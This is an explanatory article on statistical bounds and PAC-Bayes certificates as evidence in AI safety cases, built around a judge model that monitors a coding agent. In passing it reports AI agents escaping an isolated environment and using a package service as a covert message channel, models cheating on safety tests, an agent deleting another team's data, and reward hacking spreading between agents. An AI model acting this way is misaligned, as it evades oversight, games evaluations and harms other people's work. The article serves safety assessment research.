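# Statistical generalization certificates as evidence in AI safety cases

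## What is a safety case, and where would a generalization certificate fit in one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases, and some companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, now do too. Much of the evidence these companies can offer is experimental. They run the model on many tasks and count the failures. A generalization certificate extends this evidence to untested inputs by giving a proved upper bound on how often the trained model fails on them. Developers can compute the bound from tests on data they kept out of training, from how far training moved the model away from a reference point they chose beforehand, or from the number of bits needed to describe the trained model. The certificate's value as evidence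 depends on what the proof covers and what the safety case must show.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Recent safety cases for AI often follow a layout of claims, arguments and evidence, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, such as "this model cannot write working malware". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result or a simulation. An argument is the rule that connects the two and gives the reason the evidence supports the claim.

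A safety case for an aircraft's control system starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe and breaks it into claims about components, processes and operating conditions. It keeps dividing these until each claim is small enough for a design check, a test report or a formal proof to support it. A reviewer can then challenge each step separately, for instance by accepting a test report but rejecting the inference from it to the claim it is meant to support.

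This method was developed for machines that behave predictably, and it is harder to apply to AI systems. An engineer can look for the hazards of a braking system by fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of component faults that could cause it. A large neural network has no comparable parts list, and its developers discover its capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Often there is no agreed correct answer to test against, so evaluators compare the system with an existing human or automated process that nobody formally certified. A company that builds on another firm's model may also find that the supplier has changed it without notice. Lee and colleagues argue that, as a result, the reasoning in AI safety cases shifts from deduction toward induction and statistical inference.

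A generalization certificate fits here. It uses a theorem to derive a bound from empirical data. The supplier's unannounced update is a problem for it too, because a certificate covers one particular model and lapses when that model changes.

### Who asks for safety cases in late 2026

Google has the most settled requirement. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 17, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. When a model reaches one, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and a safety case informs that assessment. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, had earlier defined a safety case as an "assessable argument" that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and required a corporate governance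 body to approve it before general release. To decide whether the risk is acceptable, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how wide the deployment is, what comparable public models already allow, and how often similar harms have occurred. It says these assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team writes the safety case. Another team member then writes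 a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI plans to pause all affected training runs.

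OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes layered safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, internal use, and release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, and OpenAI will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. OpenAI tightened these rules after its research models got out of their isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

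Anthropic's written policy has moved the other way. In February 2026 it still required an "affirmative case" about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, once a model passed a certain threshold of skill at AI research. Later that month, according to its log of policy changes, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all its deployed models together. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety, for instance that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet its recommendations alone, because it believes that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

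Governments ask for safety cases less directly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says that company frameworks like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. When OpenAI (2026) announced how it meets the Californian and European rules, it listed risk assessment and mitigation, reports on its models, security, incident response and outside expert input, but not a safety case. In September 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States and backed Californian bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. So the explicit demand for safety cases comes mainly from developers, and people inside the same companies mostly decide whether a case is good enough. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide, and warns that one developer's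 idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A certificate is appealing here because an outsider with the test data can recompute it and get the same number.

### A coding agent and its judge

A company might use a coding agent, an AI model that edits files, runs commands and installs software with little supervision. A smaller AI model, the judge, would read each action before it takes effect and block those it classifies as harmful, such as deleting a customer database or sending passwords to an outside server. In a similar arrangement, OpenAI generally requires its staff to use a tool named Auto-Review with its coding agent Codex. The tool judges actions that look risky and, 日本時事新聞 reports, hands them back to the user.

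In its safety case, the company claims that the judge errs on at most 1% of actions. An error is either letting a harmful action through or blocking a harmless one. The 1% figure is illustrative. In practice, the limit might come from a risk threshold, a level of risk above which a rule forbids deployment or requires further safeguards.

A percentage of actions means little until someone says which actions. An agent that mostly edits text files and an agent that mostly runs database commands present the judge with different work, and the same judge may do well on the one and badly on the other. Statisticians describe the mix with a distribution, which assigns a probability to every action that might turn up. The judge's failure rate is the probability that it errs on an action drawn from a specified distribution. (Learning theorists call this the population risk.)

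Measuring the failure rate exactly would mean checking every action the agent might ever take. The company can instead estimate it by collecting a random sample of actions, asking experts to label each one harmful or harmless, and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts. If the judge gets 3 of 1,000 wrong, the estimate is 0.3%, which may be too low because the sample happened to include few of the actions the judge gets wrong. A certificate adds a margin to the estimate to account for that possibility.

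In symbols, let R be the judge's failure rate, S the sample, and B(S) the bound that the company computes from the sample. The method of computing B is valid at confidence level 1 − δ if

Pr[ R ≤ B(S) ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over the random draw of S. Setting δ = 0.05 gives the usual 95%. In this example the judge is finished before testing starts, so R is one unknown number, and only S and B(S) change from draw to draw.

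The sentence "at most 1% failures, with 95% confidence" therefore contains two probabilities. The 1% means that over a long run of actions, the judge gives a wrong verdict on no more than ten in a thousand, on average. The 95% means that if the company repeated the whole exercise many times, with a fresh test sample each time, at least 95 in 100 of the bounds it computed would be true. The others would come from samples on which the judge happened to look better than it is. Even an ordinary sample can make a judge look better than it is. For example, a judge with a true failure rate of 2% will make no mistakes on 100 random actions about 13% of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13).

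The company has only one sample and cannot tell whether it is a lucky one. Waiting does not help, because the bound was either true or false when the company computed it, and that does not change while the judge and the distribution stay the same. Each further action only adds another chance of a wrong verdict. If the bound is false, the confidence level alone does not limit how far the failure rate can be above 1%.

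### From test results to a safe deployment

The relevant part of the company's safety case is a chain of four statements:

1. **Test results.** On a random sample of the agent's actions, the judge disagreed with the experts' labels a certain number of times.
2. **Bound.** The judge errs on at most 1% of actions, with 95% confidence.
3. **Blocking.** The judge blocks the agent's harmful actions.
4. **Top claim.** The deployment is acceptably safe.

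The certificate proves only the step from the test results to the bound. The proof assumes that the experts labelled the actions correctly, that nobody used the test actions to train or select the judge, and that the judge in use is the one the company tested. The company has to establish these facts by ordinary record-keeping.

The bound alone is not enough to support the claim about blocking. Suppose that one action in a thousand is harmful. A judge that approves everything then errs on only 0.1% of actions, which is well inside the bound, but blocks nothing. To support the claim, the company has to certify an error rate far below the frequency of harmful actions, or measure the judge's miss rate on harmful actions alone. The second option requires a representative collection of harmful actions, which are rare in the company's logs. The company also needs evidence about the surrounding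 software, since a judge cannot block an action it never receives. OpenAI's July incident shows how such a gap can arise. According to 日本時事新聞, the models wrote files to an internal service meant for fetching software packages, used it as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and reached the internet through it.

The last step, from blocking to a safe deployment, depends on facts about harm. If an agent takes a million actions a month, the judge could give up to 10,000 wrong verdicts a month, on average, without violating the bound. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm the worst of those actions can do and whether someone can undo it in time. Harm can also come from actions that each look innocent, such as several small edits that together introduce a security flaw. The company must therefore argue separately about severity, recovery,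 and dangers unrelated to the judge, such as theft of the model. OpenAI's own scheme combines safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions with three other layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, and monitoring it with people ready to intervene. A full safety case would need separate evidence for each layer.

### Three assumptions behind the bound

The proof of the bound also depends on how the tested actions relate to those the judge will evaluate in use. Textbook certificates assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each action is drawn separately from the same distribution and gives no information about the next. This assumption can fail in several ways, and it helps to distinguish three overlapping conditions.

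Examples are **exchangeable** if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. This condition is weaker than i.i.d. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each ace dealt makes another ace less likely. Some certificates need only exchangeable data, not i.i.d. data. For the judge, the tested and future actions must be exchangeable when taken together.

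The bound assumes a **fixed distribution**: for as long as the company relies on the bound, the actions the judge evaluates in use come from the same mix as the company's test sample. A difference between the mix in use and the mix sampled for the test is called a distribution shift.

**No adaptive inputs.** An adaptive input is one chosen in response to the model's behavior. The assumption is that no user, attacker or coding agent picks actions based on what the judge has let through or seems likely to miss.

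## How small a failure rate can held-out testing certify?

A held-out bound, a certificate based on test data alone, depends only on the number of tests and the number of failures, not on the model's size or design. If every test passes, a developer needs about 3,000 tests to certify a failure rate of at most one in a thousand at 95% confidence, and about three million to certify one in a million. The developer needs more tests if some fail or if it has used the same tests before.

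### When every test passes

Suppose that the judge watching the coding agent errs on a random action with probability p. If the company tests it on n independently drawn actions, the judge gets all of them right with probability

(1 − p)^n.

A judge that errs on 1% of actions has a 0.99^299 chance, just under 5%, of getting 299 in a row right, and a worse judge has a smaller chance. So if the company decides beforehand to declare "at most 1%" only if the judge makes no errors on 299 actions, a judge with a higher failure rate will pass at most 5% of the time.

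For the general formula, set (1 − p)^n equal to δ, the accepted probability of a false bound, and solve for p:

B = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but every tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many.

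### When some tests fail

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the exact bound for tests with failures in 1934. If the judge makes x mistakes in n tests, the bound is the p that solves

Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = δ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k tests out of n. The left side is the probability that a judge with failure rate p makes x mistakes or fewer. Above the bound, a record this good would have a probability below δ. With x = 0 only the first term remains, and the equation becomes the one for a clean record.

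The judge that got 3 of 1,000 actions wrong has a Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.77%, so the company can claim "at most 1%". A fourth mistake would have raised the bound to 0.91%, and a fifth would have raised it above 1%. The company has to fix the number of tests in advance, because otherwise it could keep testing until a lucky stretch brought the bound under 1%.

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives a simpler bound:

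R ≤ x/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

It also covers graded scores between 0 and 1, such as severity ratings, where Clopper-Pearson handles only pass or fail. The price of this generality is that it allows for the largest variation such scores could have. For 3 mistakes in 1,000 it gives 4.2%, which is useless for a 1% claim. Its margin shrinks with the square root of n, so it falls further behind as the target gets smaller. These are the independent tests needed at 95% confidence:

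| Failure rate to certify | No failures | One failure | No failures, using Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 150 million |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 1.5 trillion |

The two methods give closer bounds when failures are common. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs of cybersecurity tests, or 14.1%. If those runs were independent, the Clopper-Pearson bound would be 17.0% and Hoeffding's 19.7%. Neither bound allows for mistakes in the labels. AISI, the British institute that ran the tests, used an AI model to spot the cheating and warns that the model may have missed some. If the model missed up to a fifth of the cases, the Clopper-Pearson bound would rise to about 21%.

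Requiring zero mistakes also rejects good judges. A judge with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half of the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a mistake. The company can improve those odds by running 17,000 tests, which lets it allow up to ten mistakes and still certify 0.1%. The same judge then passes about three-quarters of the time.

Labelling is likely to cost more than running the tests. An expert who spends one minute on each action would need 50,000 hours, about 25 working years, to label three million. An AI model could do it faster, but it would have to mislabel fewer than one action in a million. If one label in a thousand is wrong, even a perfect judge will appear to fail about three times in 3,000 tests. Certifying the rate at which the judge misses harmful actions takes more labels for the same bound. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the company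 has to label about 300,000 random actions to find 300 harmful ones, and if the judge catches all 300, that certifies only that it misses at most 1% of harmful actions.

### The price of reusing a test set

These calculations assume one finished judge and one round of testing. A developer is more likely to train many versions and keep the one that scores best. Suppose the developer trains 1,000 versions, all with a true failure rate just above 0.1%. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a mistake, so about 50 will pass on average. If the developer certifies that one of these has a failure rate of at most 0.1%, the certificate is false.

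The usual correction is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total risk at 5%, the company allows each of the 1,000 versions a risk of 0.005%. It then needs ln(1,000/0.05)/0.001, or about 9,900, clean tests, up from 3,000. The number of tests only about triples because it grows with the logarithm of the number of versions.

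This correction works if the company had fixed all 1,000 versions before it looked at any results. Often it has not. An engineer sees that version 12 failed, changes the training data and submits version 13, which now depends on the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to count the cost. If the engineer has received k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k possible histories, and each leads to one final judge. A union bound over all of them gives

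n ≈ ( ln(1/δ) + k ln 2 ) / p.

After 100 rounds of yes-or-no feedback from the test set, supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 72,000 tests with no failures. Each bit of feedback adds roughly 700 tests. Choosing among 1,000 fixed versions has the same effect as about ten bits of feedback. In compression bounds, each bit of a model's description length raises the required sample size in the same way.

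Fewer clean tests are needed if most of the answers are the same. SparseValidate, one of Dwork and colleagues' two algorithms, relies on the fact that a long record of "yes" with a few "no"s has a short description. If at most five of the 100 answers are "no", there are about 79 million possible histories, and about 21,000 clean tests are enough.

A company can avoid most of this burden by doing all its tuning on one test set and keeping another sealed for the final version. For a single final test, 3,000 sealed cases are enough. But if the judge fails and the company revises it and draws a new sealed set, the risk of a lucky pass grows with each attempt, even though no data are reused. A company that submits twenty bad judges, each with a 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. To keep the overall risk at 5% over twenty attempts, it must require each judge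 to complete about 6,000 cases without a failure. An outside auditor therefore needs a log of every earlier use of the tests and every failed attempt, because the test data and final score alone don't show which sample size applies.

Dwork and colleagues' other algorithm, Thresholdout, also known as the reusable holdout, lets the developer study the training data freely but query the test set only through the algorithm. For each query, Thresholdout compares the average on the training data with the average on the test set. If they are close, it reports only that. If they differ, the developer has overfitted, and the algorithm returns the test-set average with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits any single record's influence on the published result, so the developer cannot detect the influence of single test cases and tune the model to them.

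With n test cases, Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in n, provided that the developer overfits at most about n² times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this quadratic limit as a weakness and proposes a method that covers a broader class of hypotheses, for use as a final check before publication. For a safety case, the noise in Thresholdout's answers matters more than this limit. Thresholdout controls the absolute error of an average, much as Hoeffding's inequality does, and an error of half a percentage point is five times a failure rate of 0.1%. The guarantee covers overfitting by the developer, but it assumes i.i.d. data and does not ensure that the test cases are representative.

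### Many runs of a few scenarios

Testing an agent takes longer than testing a judge because each test needs a working environment with files, tools and a task, so evaluators tend to build few scenarios and run each several times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

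Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the 25 scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Five runs of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs per model, but the total is probably higher, because Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% does not correspond to a whole number of runs out of 125. The confidence interval for that score is 1.2% to 7.8%.

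Suppose a model had no failures in 125 runs, five in each of 25 scenarios. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.4%. But a model that behaves well in a scenario once will often behave well there again, so the repeat runs add little evidence. In the extreme case, where all five runs of a scenario always turn out the same, the 125 runs count as only 25 tests and the bound is 11.3%. The correct bound is between these two figures, depending on how strongly the runs of one scenario resemble each other.

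Even the 11.3% figure is valid only if the 25 scenarios are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet in use. Suppose an agent always cheats in 2% of those situations and never in the others. The probability that a random sample of 25 situations includes none in which it cheats is about 60% (0.98^25). Running each scenario five thousand times instead of five would not change this probability, because the extra runs only provide information about the same 25 scenarios. Learning how the agent behaves in other situations requires testing more scenarios.

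Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios themselves, which suits the tracker's purpose because identical tasks make it easy to compare models. But these tasks do not yield a failure rate for any particular company's deployment. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built.

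Agents that work together are also harder to certify, because their failures are not independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that cheating spreads from one agent to another. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A network of 256 agents is therefore closer to one independent test than to 256. A company that wants to certify a team of agents should draw whole teams at random and count the teams that fail.

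### Searching for rarer failures

Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, because nearly every test passes. Several groups have looked for ways to learn more from each test. Their results differ in whether they are proved and in what the proofs establish.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The possible answers form a tree, and the probability of a branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. The paper's algorithm searches this tree. When it reaches a branch whose text is already harmful, it adds that branch's probability to a running total and searches elsewhere. Since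 the branches do not overlap, the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm.

To find harmful branches quickly, the algorithm compares the model's average internal activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, then searches first where the activations lean toward the harmful side. If the activations are a poor guide, the search is slower and the bound is weaker, but the bound still holds.

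In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for Python packages for hacking a neighbor's Wi-Fi. They counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three packages. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers and a Clopper-Pearson interval from zero to about 9%. At the most favorable settings, the tree search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 100 million. The upper limit of 9% is so high partly because 1,000 tokens allow very few answers, about 38 judging by the interval. A few million sampled answers would lower the limit to about one in a million if none were harmful.

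If a safety case claims that the model gives a harmful answer to this prompt less than once in a billion tries, the lower bound refutes that claim. The refutation depends on the definition of harm but not on a confidence level. The same bound cannot support a safety claim, because it is consistent with a true probability of either 4 in 100 million or 5%. A lower bound of zero would not support one either, since the search may have missed the harmful branches. Developers can still train the model against the harmful answers that the method finds.

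*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the number of answers a model can generate to a given prompt before the first unsafe one. Unlike with a failure rate, a higher bound is better. The method uses survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last, and calibrates its predictions on held-out prompts using conformal prediction. The guarantee holds for any distribution of prompts, as long as the new prompts are exchangeable with the held-out ones. But it is an average over prompts, so a method with 90% coverage may be wrong about one prompt in ten, and those may be the dangerous ones. A long time is also hard to observe. If a prompt yields nothing unsafe in 1,000 tries, the data show only that the first unsafe answer comes later than that.

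Other methods give estimates without a proof. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), try two approaches on small models. One samples inputs that are more likely to trigger the rare output, then corrects for the bias. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. Erik Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), estimate how likely each prompt in a sample is to produce the unwanted behavior. They track how the highest of these probabilities grows with sample size and extend the trend to the much larger number of prompts in deployment.

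Nazeri and colleagues object that both papers offer only empirical estimates with no theoretical guarantee of accuracy. The forecasts lack a guarantee because a sample can miss rare prompts that set off the behavior. If one prompt in ten million contains an odd phrase that always sets it off, a sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt, and without one, the trend in the sample won't reveal the risk. Such forecasts can still help a company decide where to look and how much monitoring to buy. A safety case that cites one as a bound would need a separate argument that the trend continues.

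### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could confirm the failure rates such software needed. By the rule of three, confirming the figure used in aviation, one failure in a billion hours, takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A company can realistically run a few million tests on an AI model by running many copies at once, but it still can't realistically get a few billion expert labels.

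Butler and Finelli also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. The AI equivalent would be two judges, each certified to miss at most one harmful action in a thousand. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action at most once in a million. But two judges trained on similar data may well miss the same actions, and then the pair is hardly better than one judge. To confirm by testing that the pair misses at most one in a million, the company needs three million harmful actions, as many as it would need for a single judge.

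Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. Someone with almost no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for some period without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. For example, if every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after n clean tests the probability that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half.

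A stronger prior can greatly change how small a failure rate the tests can certify. Suppose the company has good reason to be 90% sure that its judge fails at most once in a million actions, and thinks that otherwise something has gone badly wrong and the judge fails once in a thousand. A judge that fails once in a thousand would pass 3,000 tests in a row only 5% of the time. If the judge passes them all, the company can therefore be more than 99% sure that it fails at most once in a million actions. Without the prior, the company would have needed to test millions of actions to support that claim.

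The result depends heavily on how often the company thinks a faulty judge would fail. If a faulty judge would fail once in 100,000 actions instead of once in a thousand, it would pass the 3,000 tests 97% of the time, and the company's confidence would rise only from 90% to 90.2%. The tests rule out failure rates well above 0.1%, but the company needs other evidence against rates between 0.1% and one in a million, such as a proof about part of the system or long experience with very similar systems.

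## How do PAC-Bayes and compression bounds certify a model from its training data?

A model's error on its own training data usually understates its failure rate, because training selected the model for doing well on those examples. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds correct for this without a separate test set, by adding a penalty that grows with how much training changed the model, measured for instance in bits. In the best recent certificates of this kind, AI safety judges err on at most 17% to 23% of the responses in a large public dataset. A sealed test set usually does as well or better. The clearest advantage of training-data bounds as evidence is that they stay valid however the developer searched for the model.

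### A share of the error budget for every model

Suppose the company trains its judge on 1,000 labelled actions and the judge gets them all right. The company cannot use the rule of three to put the failure rate at no more than 0.3%, because the rule does not apply to training examples. A lookup table that stored the 1,000 labels would also get them all right but would be useless on any other action.

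A union bound can repair this if it covers every model that training could have produced, as it did for a developer choosing among 1,000 versions. There are far too many possible models to split the 5% error budget equally among them, so compression bounds give larger shares to models with shorter descriptions.

A description is a string of bits from which a fixed program, the decoder, can rebuild the model. No description may be the beginning of another. Imagine producing bits by tossing a fair coin. The chance of spelling out the description of a model h, which is |h| bits long, is 2^(−|h|). The tosses can complete at most one description, so these chances add up to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. The bound then follows in four steps:

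1. The developer fixes the code and the decoder before seeing the data.
2. Each model h that the code can describe receives the share δ · 2^(−|h|) of the error budget δ.
3. For any single model on this list, the held-out argument works, because the list existed before the data. Putting the model's share in place of δ in the held-out formula gives the model's bound.
4. The probability that at least one of these bounds is false is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ.

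With 95% confidence, then, every bound on the list is true at once, including the one for the model that training happens to pick. If that model makes no errors on the n training examples, its bound is

R(h) ≤ 1 − (δ · 2^(−|h|))^(1/n) ≈ ( ln(1/δ) + |h| ln 2 ) / n.

If it errs on a fraction r of them, Hoeffding's inequality with the same shares gives

R(h) ≤ r + √( ( ln(1/δ) + |h| ln 2 ) / (2n) ).

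With |h| = 0, these formulas reduce to the held-out ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, |h| is 128 billion bits, and the company would need nearly 900 billion error-free examples to certify a failure rate of at most 10%.

Researchers therefore describe only how training changed an existing base model. They build the base model into the decoder, so its billions of parameters add no bits to the description. The base model can be as large and capable as they like, provided that nobody used the certification sample to train or choose it.

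### Priors, posteriors and KL divergence

PAC-Bayes is the general form of this argument. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", learning theory's name for guarantees of this type.) The developer fixes a prior P, a probability distribution over models, before seeing the sample. Afterwards the developer picks a posterior Q, another distribution over models, by any method at all. The penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

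KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) over models h drawn from Q.

The divergence is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that had little probability under P. In a standard version due to David McAllester, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors at once:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

Here R(Q) is the average failure rate of models drawn from Q, and r(Q) is their average error on the sample. If each model h has prior probability 2^(−|h|) and the posterior puts all its probability on one model, the divergence is |h| ln 2, and the PAC-Bayes bound becomes the compression bound, up to a small logarithmic term.

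The general form also covers randomized models. A developer can add random noise to the trained parameters and use the resulting distribution over models as the posterior. If the network works about as well with slightly different parameters, the posterior doesn't have to specify them precisely, and the divergence stays small. But the certificate then covers a judge that draws new parameters for each input, and companies don't deploy judges that way.

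For a long time these bounds were vacuous for neural networks. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy produced the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes certificate for a deep network in 2017, according to *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025). Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight compression bounds for image classifiers in 2022 and extended the method to large language models in 2024. Their language-model certificates cover how well a model predicts the next token of a text, which does not by itself show that the model is safe.

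### Five safety judges and an 80-bit adapter

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied compression bounds to models much like the judge in the coding-agent example. They fine-tuned each of five open safety judges, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard, on four datasets of prompts and responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the same examples were used for training and for the certificate. The certificates have 95% confidence and cover a judge that reads the outputs of one fixed generator, meaning one model or mixture of models with unchanged settings and prompts.

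The main difficulty was keeping the description of the fine-tuning short. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the judge's original weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin trainable matrices. Even this small adapter took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe on BeaverTails, the largest dataset, with 300,567 examples. At 0.8 million bits, the bound on the error rate is about 84% even if the judge makes no errors on the training data, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

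A more recent method, TinyLoRA, trains far fewer numbers. It adjusts each weight matrix along a few directions that the frozen model and a random seed determine in advance, so training only sets how far to move along each. The smallest version that Lamb and colleagues used learns one number per layer, or 32 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. They round each number to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale factor, which takes 2 bits per number and 64 bits in all. Storing a separate 16-bit scale factor for each layer would add 512 bits. Their variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale factor for the whole model, which cuts the description from 576 bits to 80.

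The table shows the range of results across the five judges. The certificates for standard LoRA were vacuous in every case.

| Dataset | Examples used to train and certify | Test error, standard LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified error, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
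| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certificates are within two percentage points of the test error. The penalty for 80 bits is tiny when spread over 300,000 examples, so almost all of the certified error is error the judge actually makes. On Egida, a collection of jailbreak attempts, the certificates are more than twice the test error for most judges.

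None of these results would support the coding-agent company's 1% claim, mainly because the judges err too often. Compression also adds errors. On BeaverTails, the test error rate of LoRA-GT judges is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than that of standard LoRA judges. Most of that increase comes from training so few numbers, and the rest from rounding them. Two-bit rounding gave the best certificates on the two small datasets, and four-bit rounding gave the best on the two large ones, where a few dozen extra bits hardly affect the certificate.

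Lamb and colleagues also certified the judges' Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge assigns to "unsafe" and the correct label, counted as 0 or 1. It matters when a company blocks an action only if that probability is above a chosen threshold. LoRA-GT gave the lowest certificate in all 40 combinations of judge, dataset and measure.

### What 80 bits cost

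Lamb and colleagues use a sharper bound than McAllester's. They write it as a minimization, but note that it is equivalent to finding the largest R that satisfies

kl(r‖R) ≤ ( KL + ln( (2 + √(2n)) / δ ) ) / n,

where kl(r‖R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln( (1 − r)/(1 − R) ), r is the error on the sample and KL is the description length times ln 2.

The code for the 80-bit adapter begins with 11 bits that give the description's length, so that the decoder can tell where it ends. The total of 91 bits contributes 91 × 0.693 = 63.1, and the logarithm at δ = 0.05 contributes 6.7. Dividing the sum, 69.8, by Egida's 792 examples gives 0.0881. If the judge makes no errors on the sample, kl(0‖R) is −ln(1 − R), so R = 1 − e^(−0.0881), or 8.4%.

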